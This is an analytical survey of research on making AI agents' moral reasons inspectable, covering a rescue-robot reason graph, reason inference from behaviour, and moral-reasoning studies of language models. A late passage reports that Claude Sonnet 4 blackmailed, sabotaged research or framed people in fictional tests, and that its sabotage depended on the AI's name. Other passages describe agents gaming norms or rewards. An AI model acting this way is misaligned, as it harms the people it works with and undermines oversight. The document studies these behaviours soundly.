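Dargasz gives the probability as 0.1 in both the first and second runs, but then describes a change from 0.1 to 0.11, so she presumably meant 0.11 for the second. It is also unclear which map she used, because she writes that only the randomness changed, but the settings in her appendix describe a nine-by-nine grid with three bridges.

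The robot put the rescue first every time, which Dargasz counts in its favour as moral robustness. A rise in the risk of drowning from 0.1 to 0.11 is morally trivial, and it would be odd for a robot to treat people differently because of it. A reward-trained agent might do so if the change crossed the point at which rushing earns more than waiting. This argument is good for a change of one percentage point but much less persuasive at a risk of 0.3, where more than half of the rescues failed. Dargasz grants that such results may make people resent the priority given to rescues.

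The graph leaves out how waiting for the bridge to clear affects survival. If the bridge clears after one step, waiting multiplies the drowning person's chance of survival by 0.9 in the first run and by 0.7 in the third. By a rough calculation, waiting would mean about 76 fewer rescues in the first run and about 124 fewer in the third, but in each run it would spare some 450 people a fall into water where they might also drown. We cannot tell from the totals whether waiting is better, because they count how often the robot cleared the water, not how many of the people in it survived.

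### When the graph is right and the conduct is wrong

In these experiments, a robot again responds to a place instead of a drowning person, even though its reasons are sound. Dargasz trained the robot on a map with two bridges, where a person on the lower shore always fell in at the same square. It rescued the person in 536 of the 537 episodes that needed a rescue. She then moved the dangerous square to the upper part of one of the bridges and changed nothing else. The robot now rescued the person in only 99 of the 396 episodes that needed a rescue.

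The robot still had a reason to rescue people. The fact that someone was drowning triggered rule δ₂, and the rescue network took control. But the network steered the robot towards the old square, most likely because it had learned a route to that square rather than how to find a person in the water. The graph correctly showed which fact moved the robot to act and which obligation it derived, so an inspector who read only the graph would have approved the robot. But the rescue network determined what "Rescue" meant in practice, and on the new map it usually meant driving to an empty stretch of shore.

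Dargasz solved the problem by training a new rescue network for 7,000 episodes and changing nothing else. She reports that the agent then made 417 rescues in 396 episodes that needed one. One of these figures is probably wrong. She may have copied the 396 from the results before the retraining, which give the same count.

The reward-trained agent did even worse after the same change. On the original map it had succeeded in all 877 episodes that needed a rescue, but on the new map it succeeded in 61 of 791 and pushed people off a bridge 7 times. Dargasz had to compute a new weight and retrain the whole policy, after which the agent succeeded in all 817. She uses this difference to argue for separate networks. The argument is reasonable because separate networks make a fault easier to repair, although someone has to notice the fault first.

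In another experiment, the safety network caused the failure. A person stood permanently on one of two bridges. When Dargasz trained the delivery network without the safety network, it learned to take the occupied bridge, which was the shorter route. Once the program blocked this step, the robot kept attempting it and made no deliveries in 1,000 episodes. Dargasz then trained the delivery network with the blocking switched on, and the robot learned to use the free bridge. It delivered the parcel every time and pushed nobody.

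She then moved the person to the other bridge. The table shows the results of 1,000 episodes with the old networks and 1,000 after retraining.

| Networks retrained | Deliveries | Pushes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 438 |
| safety | 586 | 0 |
| safety and delivery | 1,000 | 0 |

With the old networks, the robot kept using the bridge it had learned to use and pushed the person off it. The safety network had never met anyone standing there and did not rate the step as dangerous. A person on a bridge is all that rule δ₁ needs, so the graph would have shown the obligation not to push as binding while the robot pushed the person into the water. A new safety network put an end to the pushes, but the delivery network still headed for the bridge that was now blocked, and the robot sometimes wandered into the water. The reward-trained agent also failed after this change, with 195 pushes and only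 477 deliveries, until Dargasz computed a new weight and retrained it. (The thesis swaps the labels of the left and right bridges in places, but this does not affect the totals.)

The program detected no conflict in any of the episodes where the 438 pushes occurred. These pushes therefore differ from the 44 in the main run, which the priority for rescue could explain. A push without a detected conflict is a sign that a network has failed. But someone checking the robot could not rely on its record of conflicts, because the program detects a conflict only when the safety network rates the rescue network's move as unsafe. If the safety network overlooks a person, the program also misses any conflict involving that person. The pushes came to light because the simulation counted them independently.

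### What the judge and the robot mean by "rescue"

Even on a familiar map, the judge and the robot interpreted the obligations differently. Under the judge's standard, the robot should stay off the bridge while anyone is on it, and stand still if it is already there. But training penalized only actual pushes, so the robot learned to avoid pushing people but not to keep away from them. The judge's standard also requires the robot to go first to whoever fell in first. The rescue network is rewarded when nobody is left in the water, so it goes first to the nearest person, who may be someone the robot has just pushed in.

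In these cases the judge sends a correction even though the robot's rules already match its own. A correction consists of an obligation and a reason, so it cannot convey what the judge objects to, and the robot disregards it. The two could keep disagreeing about conduct indefinitely even though their graphs are identical.

The choice of rewards can do much more damage. Dargasz deliberately rewarded the rescue network only when the water was empty. If she had rewarded it for each person saved, she expects it would have learned to push people in so that it could rescue them, and the robot's graph would have looked no different. Such mistakes are easy to make. Taken literally, the formula in her thesis also gives the rescue reward when the last person in the water drowns, because the simulation removes drowned people from the map. The program cannot have worked this way, or the runs with random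 drowning times would have shown no failures.

Dargasz suggests two remedies. The moral judge could also give feedback on the robot's behaviour, from which the robot would learn a reward that reflects what the judge means by a rescue. Alternatively, engineers could define the obligation in a formal language for sequences of events and derive the reward from the definition. The robot might then find better ways of rescuing people than the judge had in mind, but the judge might not accept them.

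Whether the robot faces a dilemma depends on exactly what its duty to rescue requires. That duty is to rescue people as quickly as possible, so even a one-step delay violates it. Dargasz considers a second duty, to rescue people before they drown, which would often leave time for the person on the bridge to move on. She proposes giving the robot both duties and ranking the duty not to push between them. The robot would then push someone if this was the only way to prevent a drowning, but not just to arrive sooner. A reader cannot tell from a node labelled "Rescue" which of these duties the robot has.

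Dargasz also considers letting the robot count a slower rescue as good enough if its expected reward is above some threshold. The robot could then wait at the bridge while its graph showed a binding obligation to rescue and no conflict. Someone watching might reasonably think the graph was false, since the threshold that explained the waiting would not appear in it. She therefore sees an advantage in writing any such threshold into the premise of a rule about priorities, where people can read it and object to it.

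### What the robot did not have to learn

The corrections taught the robot only which facts gave rise to which obligations. The simulation indicated whenever someone was on the bridge or in the water, so the robot never had to recognise from a scene that a person was in danger. With two facts and two obligations, only four rules were possible, and the judge supplied the two correct ones. Dargasz also classified the obligations as a goal and a constraint in advance, and she designed and trained a network for each before the robot had any rules. If the robot had been corrected about a third obligation, it would have had no network for acting on it. Dargasz acknowledges that this fits poorly with the aim of a robot that can take on new reasons from feedback. She suggests that in a more developed system, the program would add a suitable network for a new obligation and train it alongside the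 others.

The robot's treatment of the parcel was also built in. In one test, a person was stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning. The robot could reach them directly or by a slightly longer route that passed the parcel's destination. It took the direct route and left the delivery for later. The robot had not learned to put rescue before delivery, though it would look that way to an observer, and the judge could not have changed this priority because delivery does not appear in the graph. The program takes control away from the delivery network whenever a moral goal is binding, however small the benefit to the person and however serious the delay. Dargasz thinks the longer route might well be morally acceptable here, and she suggests adding non-moral reasons to the theory so that a judge could teach the robot when delivery may come first. For now, understanding how this robot weighs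 people against parcels requires reading its program as well as its graph.

### A reason graph for a language model

Jahn and colleagues, a group that includes Dargasz, have extended the reason graph to other kinds of agent. Their design, called GRACE, places a reason theory around an existing agent, which can be a language model. They illustrate it with an imaginary AI therapist whose rules contain variables. Two of them can be written as follows:

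- Private(x) → Protect(x): if x is sensitive information about the patient, protect it.
- Wish(x) → Follow(x): if the patient expresses the wish x, follow it.

The rule about wishes has priority. For each message, the program replaces x with the details of the case, so one rule can cover wishes that nobody foresaw.

Suppose a patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is private and no other rule applies yet, so the therapist program protects the information and does nothing else. An overseer objects that it should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The program then adds the rule Risk(x) → Report(x) and ranks it above the privacy rule.

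If the patient sends the same message but adds a request not to intervene, all three rules apply. Reporting the risk takes priority over privacy, but nothing ranks it against the patient's wish, so the design permits the therapist either to report the risk or to respect the wish. The bridge robot would pick at random here, but GRACE leaves this choice, the most serious in the example, to the language model, which might estimate the danger or an intervention's chance of success. In the example it decides to report. The graph shows why the therapist was allowed to report the risk, but explaining why it did so would require interpreting the language model itself.

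The example also has a consequence that Jahn and colleagues do not discuss. In Horty's logic, a stronger rule defeats a conflicting weaker one even if the agent does not act on the stronger rule, so the reporting rule defeats the privacy rule whichever option the therapist chooses. If the therapist grants the patient's wish and reports nothing, its reason theory no longer obliges it to keep the patient's location private, even though nothing has happened to make disclosure acceptable.

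Variables also bring a limitation, because the priorities rank general rules but not different instances of the same rule. If a patient asks the therapist never to bring up his brother and later asks for help with a letter to him, the theory has no way to choose between the two wishes. The facts are also harder to obtain than in the grid world, where the simulation supplied them, because some part of the system has to recognise that a message contains a wish, a private detail or a sign of danger. If it misses the danger, the therapist will reason correctly from incomplete facts, and its graph will not show that anything is missing.

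Jahn and colleagues published the design in July 2026 and have yet to evaluate it. As evidence that it is feasible, they cite two programs that Dargasz released in January 2026, *rbama* for reinforcement learning and *guardiance* for language models, but they give no test results for either. They plan to measure how much performance an agent loses under moral guidance and how reliably it follows its norms. The evaluation will also include studies with human overseers instead of a judge whose rules were written in advance.

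## Inferring reasons from what an agent does

Most trained agents, like the bridge agent that Dargasz trained on rewards alone, have no readable store of reasons. An observer can still put such an agent in many situations, record its choices and look for a reason structure that would produce them.

### Changing one fact at a time

The simplest method is to change one morally relevant fact in a scene, keep everything else the same, and see whether the agent's choice changes. An example from *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) can show what this method misses. You have promised your mother that you will eat a piece of cake, and your hungry niece is sitting next to you. Either of you would enjoy the cake. Your niece stole a toy earlier today, which is a reason against giving her the cake, but she sincerely regrets the theft. Your mother then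 notices your niece's hungry look and releases you from your promise.

Alcaraz and colleagues assign weights to these facts. The niece's hunger counts 3 for giving her the cake, and the theft counts 3 against. Her pleasure counts 2 for giving, while your pleasure and your promise each count 2 for eating it yourself. The other two facts favour neither option but change the weight of a reason. Her regret reduces the weight of the theft from 3 to 1, and the release cancels the promise. Eating the cake therefore scores 2, and giving it away scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. The table shows what an agent with these weights would do if an experimenter removed one fact at a time.

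| Fact removed | Eat | Give | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 4 | give |
| niece's hunger | 2 | 1 | eat |
| niece's pleasure | 2 | 2 | either |
| niece's regret | 2 | 2 | either |
| mother's release | 4 | 4 | either |
| theft | 2 | 5 | give |
| your pleasure | 0 | 4 | give |
| promise | 2 | 4 | give |

The experimenter would detect only four of the seven facts. The theft and your own pleasure both carry weight, but they support the losing option, so removing them only increases the winning option's lead. In a scene without the release and the regret, the agent would eat the cake by 4 to 2, and removing the theft would reverse its choice. This kind of test shows which facts are decisive in one scene. To find all the facts that count, the experimenter has to repeat it in scenes with different combinations of facts. The experimenter also has to run each scene several times, because a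 single choice doesn't show whether the agent was indifferent or had a firm preference.

### Estimating weights from verdicts

Given enough varied scenes, one can estimate all the weights together. Alcaraz and colleagues start from a graph that lists the facts, the options and which facts affect which, but has no weights. They also have a set of cases for which they know the permissible options. A genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, then looks for weights that reproduce these verdicts:

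1. The program creates ten candidate sets of weights, with every weight at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5.
2. It scores each candidate by the number of cases in which its weights give the known verdict.
3. It keeps the better candidates and replaces the rest with new ones, each combining parts of two parents.
4. It changes one weight in each new candidate to a random value and returns to step 2, for up to 100 rounds.

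Alcaraz and colleagues tested this on artificial cases. They generated random graphs with five options and up to 100 facts, chose the weights, computed the verdicts for 500 cases and hid the weights. The program fitted 200 of these cases and predicted the other 300. It got roughly 90 per cent of them right with 50 facts, and more than 80 per cent with 100. Accuracy with 50 facts stayed above 90 per cent even when each training verdict had a 40 per cent chance of being swapped for a random one. They aimed to teach machines from correct verdicts, but the same calculation can interpret an agent if its choices replace those verdicts. The tolerance for noise would then be useful, since agents often choose inconsistently.

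However, much of this accuracy came from the graph. When Alcaraz and colleagues left every weight at 2.5, the predictions were still right in 62 to 73 per cent of cases. They attribute 30 to 40 percentage points of accuracy to good weights, but the fitted weights did only 22 to 28 points better than the constant ones. The researchers had supplied the graph, and drawing one for an agent whose reasons nobody knows would require guessing most of what the method is meant to infer.

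A good fit is also weak evidence of how the reasons combine. Alcaraz and colleagues tried four formulas for facts such as the niece's regret. One subtracts the weight of the regret from the weight of the theft, and another divides the weight of the theft by one plus the weight of the regret. In the cake example both give 1, but if the theft had a weight of 6, subtraction would give 4 and division 2. They then generated cases with each formula and fitted all four formulas to each set. Accuracy was between 90 and 96 per cent in all sixteen combinations, and the subtraction formula was less accurate on the cases it had generated than on those generated by the other formulas. Alcaraz and colleagues welcome this result because choosing the wrong formula hardly affects the predictions, but it also makes it hard to tell which formula an agent uses.

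Some differences in weight could never affect a verdict. Under the subtracting formula, doubling every weight leaves every verdict unchanged. Alcaraz and colleagues give the mother's release a weight of 3, but it would cancel the promise just as completely with a weight of 0.1.

### Mining norms from behaviour

Researchers in norm mining, also called norm learning or norm identification, try to infer a society's rules by watching its members. One popular approach relies on a signal that somebody has broken a norm, such as a punishment, and learns the norm from the situation in which the signal occurred. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) describes a different method for a newcomer to a society of artificial agents. The newcomer observes what the others do, infers their goals and works out plans for reaching them. Over time it finds states that the others always avoid or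 always visit, and it treats these as prohibited or obligatory.

For the reward-trained bridge agent, this method would probably yield a prohibition on pushing people. It might also yield an obligation to stand at the square where people usually fell in, though standing there was only a habit from training. Regular behavior can come from a norm, but also from training, the layout of the map or convenience.

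Norms are harder to infer from real societies than from simulated ones. *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database* (2020) lists methods for inferring them, from association rules to Bayesian inference, and notes that most researchers had used these methods only on simulated societies. Some had worked with real documents such as business contracts, but these often spell out obligations in words like "must" and "must not". The paper itself uses reports of international events, where information about what triggers a norm, who violates it and what sanction follows may be spread over many articles and several years.

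Observers' prior beliefs can affect the norms they infer more than the actions they see. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) reports experiments in which people inferred norms from other people's actions. A Bayesian model, which starts with a probability that the norm exists and revises it after each action, predicted their answers very well. But many participants were certain of the norm before seeing anyone act, which made it hard to detect whether seeing others comply made them more confident.

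For example, an observer might be 95 per cent sure that a norm exists, and expect people to comply 95 per cent of the time if it does and half the time if it doesn't. Seeing one person comply would raise the observer's confidence to about 97 per cent, while seeing one violation would lower it to about 66 per cent. Similarly, someone who already expects a robot to care about drowning people will learn little from watching it rescue one.

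Exceptions to norms make an agent's reasons still harder to infer. In the thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) proposes an algorithm for extracting the reasons that make a norm inapplicable in some context and those that reinstate it. Alcaraz also warns of norm avoidance, in which an agent games its norms much as other agents game their rewards. If a robot learned to frighten people off the bridge so that it could cross, an observer who counted pushes would find none and might credit it with respect for the people on the bridge.

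### Two agents that act alike

Even a complete record of an agent's choices can fit more than one reason structure. In the bridge dilemma, suppose a robot that crosses at once saves the swimmer but pushes the person on the bridge into the water with probability p. If it waits, the swimmer drowns with probability q. One agent always ranks "do not push" first, so it waits whatever the probabilities. Another compares the two risks and waits only when q is below p.

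If p is 0.5, both agents wait when q is 0.1 and when it is 0.3. Even a thousand runs at these settings would give an observer no evidence about which agent they were watching. When q is 0.6, the agent that never pushes still waits but the risk-comparing agent crosses, so an observer can tell them apart from a single run.

An agent might instead have a fixed limit and cross whenever q is above 0.5, regardless of p. Or it might count a push as twice as bad as a drowning and cross only when q is greater than 2p. The table shows each agent's choice at five settings.

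| q (drowning) | p (push) | Never pushes | Compares risks | Fixed limit | Push counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | wait | wait | wait | wait |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | wait | wait | wait | wait |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | wait | cross | cross | wait |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | wait | wait | cross | wait |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | wait | cross | cross | cross |

The last three settings separate all four agents. An experimenter who varied only the danger to the swimmer and kept p at 0.5 could never distinguish the agent that counts a push double from the one that never pushes, because the first would push only if q were greater than 1. A test is informative when the remaining candidates disagree, and an experimenter can find such cases by working out each candidate's choices beforehand.

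No set of tests can prove that an agent's ranking is absolute. An agent that counts a push as w times as bad as a drowning crosses when q > w × p. If it waits, that shows only that w is at least q/p. Waiting at q = 0.6 and p = 0.5 shows that w is at least 1.2, and waiting at q = 0.9 and p = 0.01 shows that it is at least 90. Further tests can raise this lower limit, but they can't show that w is infinite, as an absolute ranking requires. For a robot that will never face a more lopsided choice than the ones tested, the difference between a large w and an infinite one may not matter.

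Fitting a structure to an agent's choices can therefore summarize them in a way that predicts what the agent will do in similar situations, and it can rule out competing structures that made different predictions. It cannot rule out a structure that nobody has thought of, or distinguish between agents that make the same choices in every situation. For example, one robot might compare p with q each time, while another looks up the answer in a list its engineers prepared. If the list is complete, an observer can tell the robots apart only by looking inside them.

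### Norm rankings in tasks with many steps

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides 98 tasks for testing how agents rank norms. Most are variations on the trolley problem, set in a grid world where the agent has to reach a goal square while trolleys run towards people, animals or robots. The agent can pull levers and push bystanders, and the tasks differ in how many are in danger and whether the agent would have to sacrifice itself.

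Only some of these tasks can distinguish between rival rankings. In the standard lever task, pulling the lever diverts a trolley from five people to one. An agent should pull it whether it ranks avoiding personal harm first or minimising deaths first. In another task, five people die if the agent does nothing, three die if it pulls the lever, and one dies if it pushes a bystander onto the track. An agent that ranks avoiding personal harm first should pull the lever, while one that ranks minimising deaths first should push the bystander.

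Rosen and colleagues score an agent on each norm from 0 to 1 and then combine the scores, using weights steep enough to imitate a strict ranking. If avoiding personal harm comes first, the total in this task is

(200 × score for avoiding personal harm + score for minimising deaths) / 201.

Pulling the lever earns 0.997 and pushing the bystander earns 0.004. Doing nothing earns 0.995, even though two more people die than when the agent pulls the lever. The total depends almost entirely on the highest norm, so readers need the separate scores, which Rosen and colleagues also report, to tell whether an agent responds to the other norms at all.

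Of the several reinforcement learning methods tested, an agent whose reward included a penalty for violating the norms did best in every task. In one task that involved pushing, a lever and self-sacrifice, it scored 0.996, while an agent trained only to reach the goal scored 0.192. But an agent that moved at random scored 0.955, higher than an agent trained to keep its violations below a limit, which scored 0.849. The random agent has no ranking of norms, and it probably did well because it rarely made the particular moves needed to push someone onto the track. Scores on this benchmark therefore need to be compared with what an agent could achieve without following any norm.

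The agent trained only to reach the goal was good at protecting itself and bad at protecting people, because it lost 100 points if a trolley hit it and nothing if a trolley hit someone else.

Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that the classic lever and pushing tasks differ in causation and responsibility as well as in how personal the harm is. An agent that pulls the lever but refuses to push could be responding to any of these differences. Rosen and colleagues' framework also assumes that one of two norms always outranks the other, so it cannot represent an agent that gives both equal weight.

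### Transfer to unlike cases

An agent that had only learned what to do in its training cases could pass many of these tests if they resembled those cases. The strongest behavioural test is therefore transfer, in which the agent faces cases that look different but call for the same reasons. The reward-trained bridge agent failed even a mild version of this test when Dargasz moved the square where people fell in.

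In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) tried to teach a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to follow a moral theory in new dilemmas. They had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, answer 680 two-option dilemmas, once as a utilitarian, once as a deontologist and once as a virtue ethicist. In one dilemma, about a wounded enemy soldier who will soon be able to fight again, the utilitarian answer was to kill him and the other two theories favoured refusing. An and Du kept the 171 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed, used 119 for training and tested the model on 50 others. They trained a separate copy of the model for each theory. Each copy earned 3 points for a choice that matched its theory and lost 1 for the opposite choice, and it could earn up to 2 more for using words typical of the theory.

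The utilitarian model's score on the test dilemmas rose from 0.207 to 0.964, and the deontological model's from 0.207 to 0.657. Training for virtue ethics did not improve on the starting score of 0.586.

To produce these scores, An and Du calculate how often the model's choices match each theory, then convert the three rates into shares that add up to 1, so the scores are not percentages of correct choices. The conversion can magnify differences, depending on a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, for example, a model that matched utilitarianism in 80 per cent of cases and each of the other theories in 40 per cent would score about 0.96. An and Du also report the best score that each model reached on the test dilemmas during training. This makes little difference for the utilitarian model, which peaked at the last step, but the deontological model peaked halfway through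 and then got worse.

The results show that training affected choices in dilemmas the model had not seen, so it did more than memorise answers. It is less clear whether it learned utilitarian reasons. The test dilemmas came from the same collection as the training ones, and a model that preferred whichever option broke a rule might have done well on both. Dilemmas where breaking the rule also leads to worse consequences could distinguish such a model from a utilitarian one. But all three theories would tend to agree on these, and An and Du had removed the dilemmas on which the theories agreed, which helped tell the theories apart.

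In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested transfer to situations less like those used in training. They put older versions of Claude, the company's language model, in fictional situations where the model could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such an action in 22 per cent of cases.

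Training the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant behaved well in very similar situations reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues then generated new examples with added instructions, such as being open about uncertainty and respecting human decisions, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant in these examples behaved no differently but explained its ethical reasons more often. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3 per cent. The amount of data did not explain the difference, since a comparison with equal numbers of examples gave similar results. But the instructions also favoured particular values, such as deference to people, so the two sets may have differed in more than how often they gave reasons.

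Another set of examples contained no temptations for the assistant. Instead, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave. Training on these examples worked as well as training on the best examples that resembled the tests, and it took a small fraction of the data. The quality of the advice was crucial. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate of misconduct was 19 per cent.

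The model trained on advice also did best in a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on situations like those in the tests had improved the test results without a corresponding improvement in separate audits. The two kinds of training would have looked equally good from the test results alone.

Such wide transfer may be unusual. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues found an example in Claude Sonnet 4 before they retrained it. In a story about cancer research, the model was much more likely to commit sabotage if the AI in the story was not called Claude. The model's good conduct therefore depended partly on the AI's name, which is morally irrelevant.

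The transfer from advice to action is good evidence that the model learned more than a set of cases, but it does not show which reasons the model learned. Kutasov and colleagues also reduced misconduct by training on stories about admirable AIs, many of which described only ordinary difficult conversations. Training may therefore have given the model a general tendency to act like a decent character instead of a set of particular reasons. Still more simply, the model may have learned to avoid drastic action, since restraint was the right choice in all three kinds of test. One could check this with situations where the constitution's reasons favour stepping in, for example to warn someone of a danger that a cautious assistant would not mention.

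## Inferring reasons from what a language model writes

Many reason structures can fit the same choices, but a language model can also write out its reasons. Asked about the bridge dilemma, it might write: "Someone is drowning, so I should go to them. Crossing now could knock the other person in. A likely death matters more than a possible fall, so I will cross." This text gives the relevant facts, the actions they favour and the reason that prevails, and it may include reasons that no experimenter would have thought to test. A researcher has to turn the text into a reason structure, without adding anything to it, before asking whether these reasons produced the verdict.

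### From text to structure

Researchers usually label each step of the reasoning by the consideration it invokes, such as the danger to the swimmer, and count how often each label occurs and how often the label changes from one step to the next. Neither count recovers a reason graph, because the counts don't show which consideration has priority. If the possible fall outranked the likely death in the passage about the bridge, the verdict would be reversed but the labels and transitions would be the same. To recover the priority, researchers must link each premise to the conclusion it supports and record which conclusion prevails.

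Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, tested how well models make such links. They took arguments from encyclopedia articles on consequentialism (which judges actions by their outcomes), deontology (which judges them by duties and rules) and virtue ethics (which looks to character). They gave a model a passage with either the premises or the conclusion of an argument and asked it to supply the other. One argument imagines a machine that guarantees a life of pleasure cut off from reality. If pleasure and pain were all that mattered, the argument goes, it would be irrational to refuse the machine. Refusing it is not irrational, so pleasure is not the only thing of intrinsic value.

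Twelve models had F1 scores between 0.39 and 0.51. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's claims that are correct with the share of the correct claims that it found. Much of the shortfall came from the test itself. Models often listed three to six conclusions where the reference answer had one. If a model split a two-part claim into two correct halves, the grading program often matched neither half and gave no credit. When Kierans and colleagues told the models how many premises to find, Claude Opus 4.5's score on those questions rose from 0.51 to 0.66.

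Removing the passage barely lowered the models' scores for finding conclusions, and often raised them, because the models had already learned these arguments in training. A researcher who uses one model to extract the structure of another model's reasoning may therefore get the textbook argument for the verdict instead of the argument in the text. For example, the passage about the bridge does not include the premise that one should always minimise deaths, but an extractor could easily add it.

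### Sixteen rationales in trolley problems

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, labelled models' reasoning on a large scale with a scheme called MoralLens. They wrote 640 short cases in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose whom to save, for example a doctor or a criminal. The people differ in age, gender, social status and fitness, and the groups differ in size.

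After reading about 100 responses, the researchers drew up a list of 16 rationales. Eight count as consequentialist, such as saving more lives or saving the person who will contribute more to society, and the rest as deontological, such as treating all lives as equal or protecting the vulnerable. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, lists the rationales in each response from most to least relevant. Its labels agreed well with human labels, with an F1 of 0.82.

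The first rationale on the judge's list has a weight of 1, the second ½, the third ⅓ and so on. If C, D and O are the total weights of the consequentialist, deontological and other rationales, the score for a response is

(C − D) / (C + D + O).

Scores run from −1, for purely deontological reasoning, to +1. A response that appeals mainly to saving more lives and secondarily to the equal value of lives scores (1 − ½) / (1 + ½), or 0.33.

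The models' average score was 0.05 when they reasoned before deciding and 0.23 when they decided first and explained afterwards. This difference is better supported than Samway and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning before a decision tends to favour deontology, because an average of 0.05 is close to even and slightly on the consequentialist side.

They also found that every model reasoned more deontologically when the two groups were the same size. A model with one fixed set of reasons would show the same pattern, because saving more lives cannot be a reason when both options save the same number. The pattern therefore need not mean that the models changed their moral outlook from case to case.

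Reasoning before deciding also made models more likely to save the larger group when group sizes differed (79 per cent of the time, against 64 per cent when they decided first). Explanations written after the decision were more consequentialist, even though those decisions saved fewer people. This is possible because "save the doctor, who will save others" also counts as consequentialist, and it can favour one doctor over five criminals. Conversely, models that often appealed to the equal value of lives, a deontological rationale, tended to save the larger group. The 16 rationales are therefore a better guide to a model's priorities than the two theories they are grouped under.

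Samway and colleagues suspect that models that decide first rely on associations with kinds of people and then construct a justification. They report that when the reasoning comes first, how often a model cites a given rationale correlates more strongly with how often it saves the larger group. But this correlation compares whole models rather than individual decisions, so a model could often mention the number of lives and often save the larger group without the first causing the second. The 15-point change in choices is better evidence that writing reasons first affects choices, though it does not show which reason was responsible.

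Training can also change a model's stated reasons without much changing its overall pattern of choices. Samway and colleagues compared versions of the model Tülu trained on different collections of human or machine preferences. One version saved the larger group in 59 per cent of cases and another in 61 per cent, but the first scored 0.18 for its reasoning and the second 0.41.

### Ethical frameworks step by step

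Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, followed how the considerations change within a single piece of reasoning. They drew 400 cases from each of three collections. *Moral Stories* asks which of two actions is morally better, *ETHICS* includes questions such as whether an excuse is reasonable, and *Social Chemistry 101* asks for a rating of everyday conduct on a five-point scale. Three models had to reason about each case in four steps:

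1. identify the key moral issue
2. consider the intentions and context
3. evaluate the situation from multiple perspectives
4. integrate the analysis into a final judgment.

A scoring model, GPT-OSS-120B, then divided 100 points for each step among five ethical frameworks. These were Kantian deontology, virtue ethics, act utilitarianism (a form of consequentialism that maximises overall welfare), contractualism (which asks whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an action) and contractarianism (which asks what self-interested people would agree to). The framework with the most points is dominant at that step. For example, if the dominant frameworks over four steps are deontology, deontology, utilitarianism and utilitarianism, the framework changes in one of three transitions. If they are deontology, virtue ethics, utilitarianism and deontology, it changes in all three.

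The table shows the results for 3,596 pieces of reasoning, or traces. The last column gives the framework with the highest average score at each step.

| Model | Transitions with a change | Traces with one framework | Leading framework, steps 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.7% | 17.8% | duty, duty, welfare, duty |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.7% | 17.7% | virtue, virtue, welfare, virtue |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55.4% | 16.4% | duty, virtue, welfare, welfare |

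These labels are not random. If each step were equally likely to have any of the five frameworks, 80 per cent of transitions would change framework and fewer than 1 per cent of traces would keep the same one throughout.

Changing frameworks is not necessarily a fault either, since someone can care about both duties and welfare. In a separate experiment with six OpenAI models, Huang and colleagues found 60.8 per cent accuracy when models reasoned in steps and chose their own frameworks. Accuracy was between 53 and 54 per cent when models had to use one assigned framework, wrote freely instead of in steps, or both. However, the figures for assigned frameworks average over all five, including ones that suit a given question badly. A model with a settled outlook might do better. In the main experiment, traces that kept one framework led to the right answer 63.8 per cent of the time, compared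 with 61.8 per cent for those that changed at every step, a difference that could easily be chance.

Models were easier to persuade when their reasoning had changed framework. Huang and colleagues took 40 traces from Llama and Qwen and challenged each with three messages, one appealing to consequences, one to expert authority and one to emotion. The models modified or reversed their judgment in 88 per cent of the challenges to traces that had changed framework and 68 per cent of those to consistent ones. The models almost always gave way to authority, perhaps because that message ended with a question about how the model would revise its judgment. The groups differed most on the appeal to consequences, at 80 against 40 per cent. The result is preliminary because each group had only 20 traces, and the reported significance test (p = 0.015) treats the three challenges to each trace as if they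 were independent.

### What the prompt and the scorer contribute

The four steps themselves probably cause many of the changes. The second step is a question about intentions, which encourages talk of character, and the third is a request for several perspectives, which encourages a survey of who gains and who loses. A model with one stable outlook could seem to switch frameworks just by answering four different questions. Utilitarianism ranked first at the third step in all three models, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may have contributed.

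Huang and colleagues chose four steps because models "naturally" produced that number in 61 per cent of an earlier set of responses. But in the prompt for those responses, they had suggested using two to five steps and given an example with three labelled steps, about the key issue, the intentions and the consequences. GPT-4o reused the example's labels in 261 of its 280 four-step responses. The researchers later replaced "consequences and harms" with "multiple perspectives" to make the third step neutral, but the plan still came largely from their own prompt.

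The prompt does not make changes of framework inevitable, however. When Huang and colleagues told models to reason in steps within one framework, the dominant framework changed in only about 6 per cent of transitions. The content of the case also mattered. In all three models, questions about duties most often ended with deontology, and questions about character traits most often ended with virtue ethics. Reordering the four instructions would help separate the influence of the prompt from that of the case, because a rise in utilitarianism caused by the wording would move with the third instruction.

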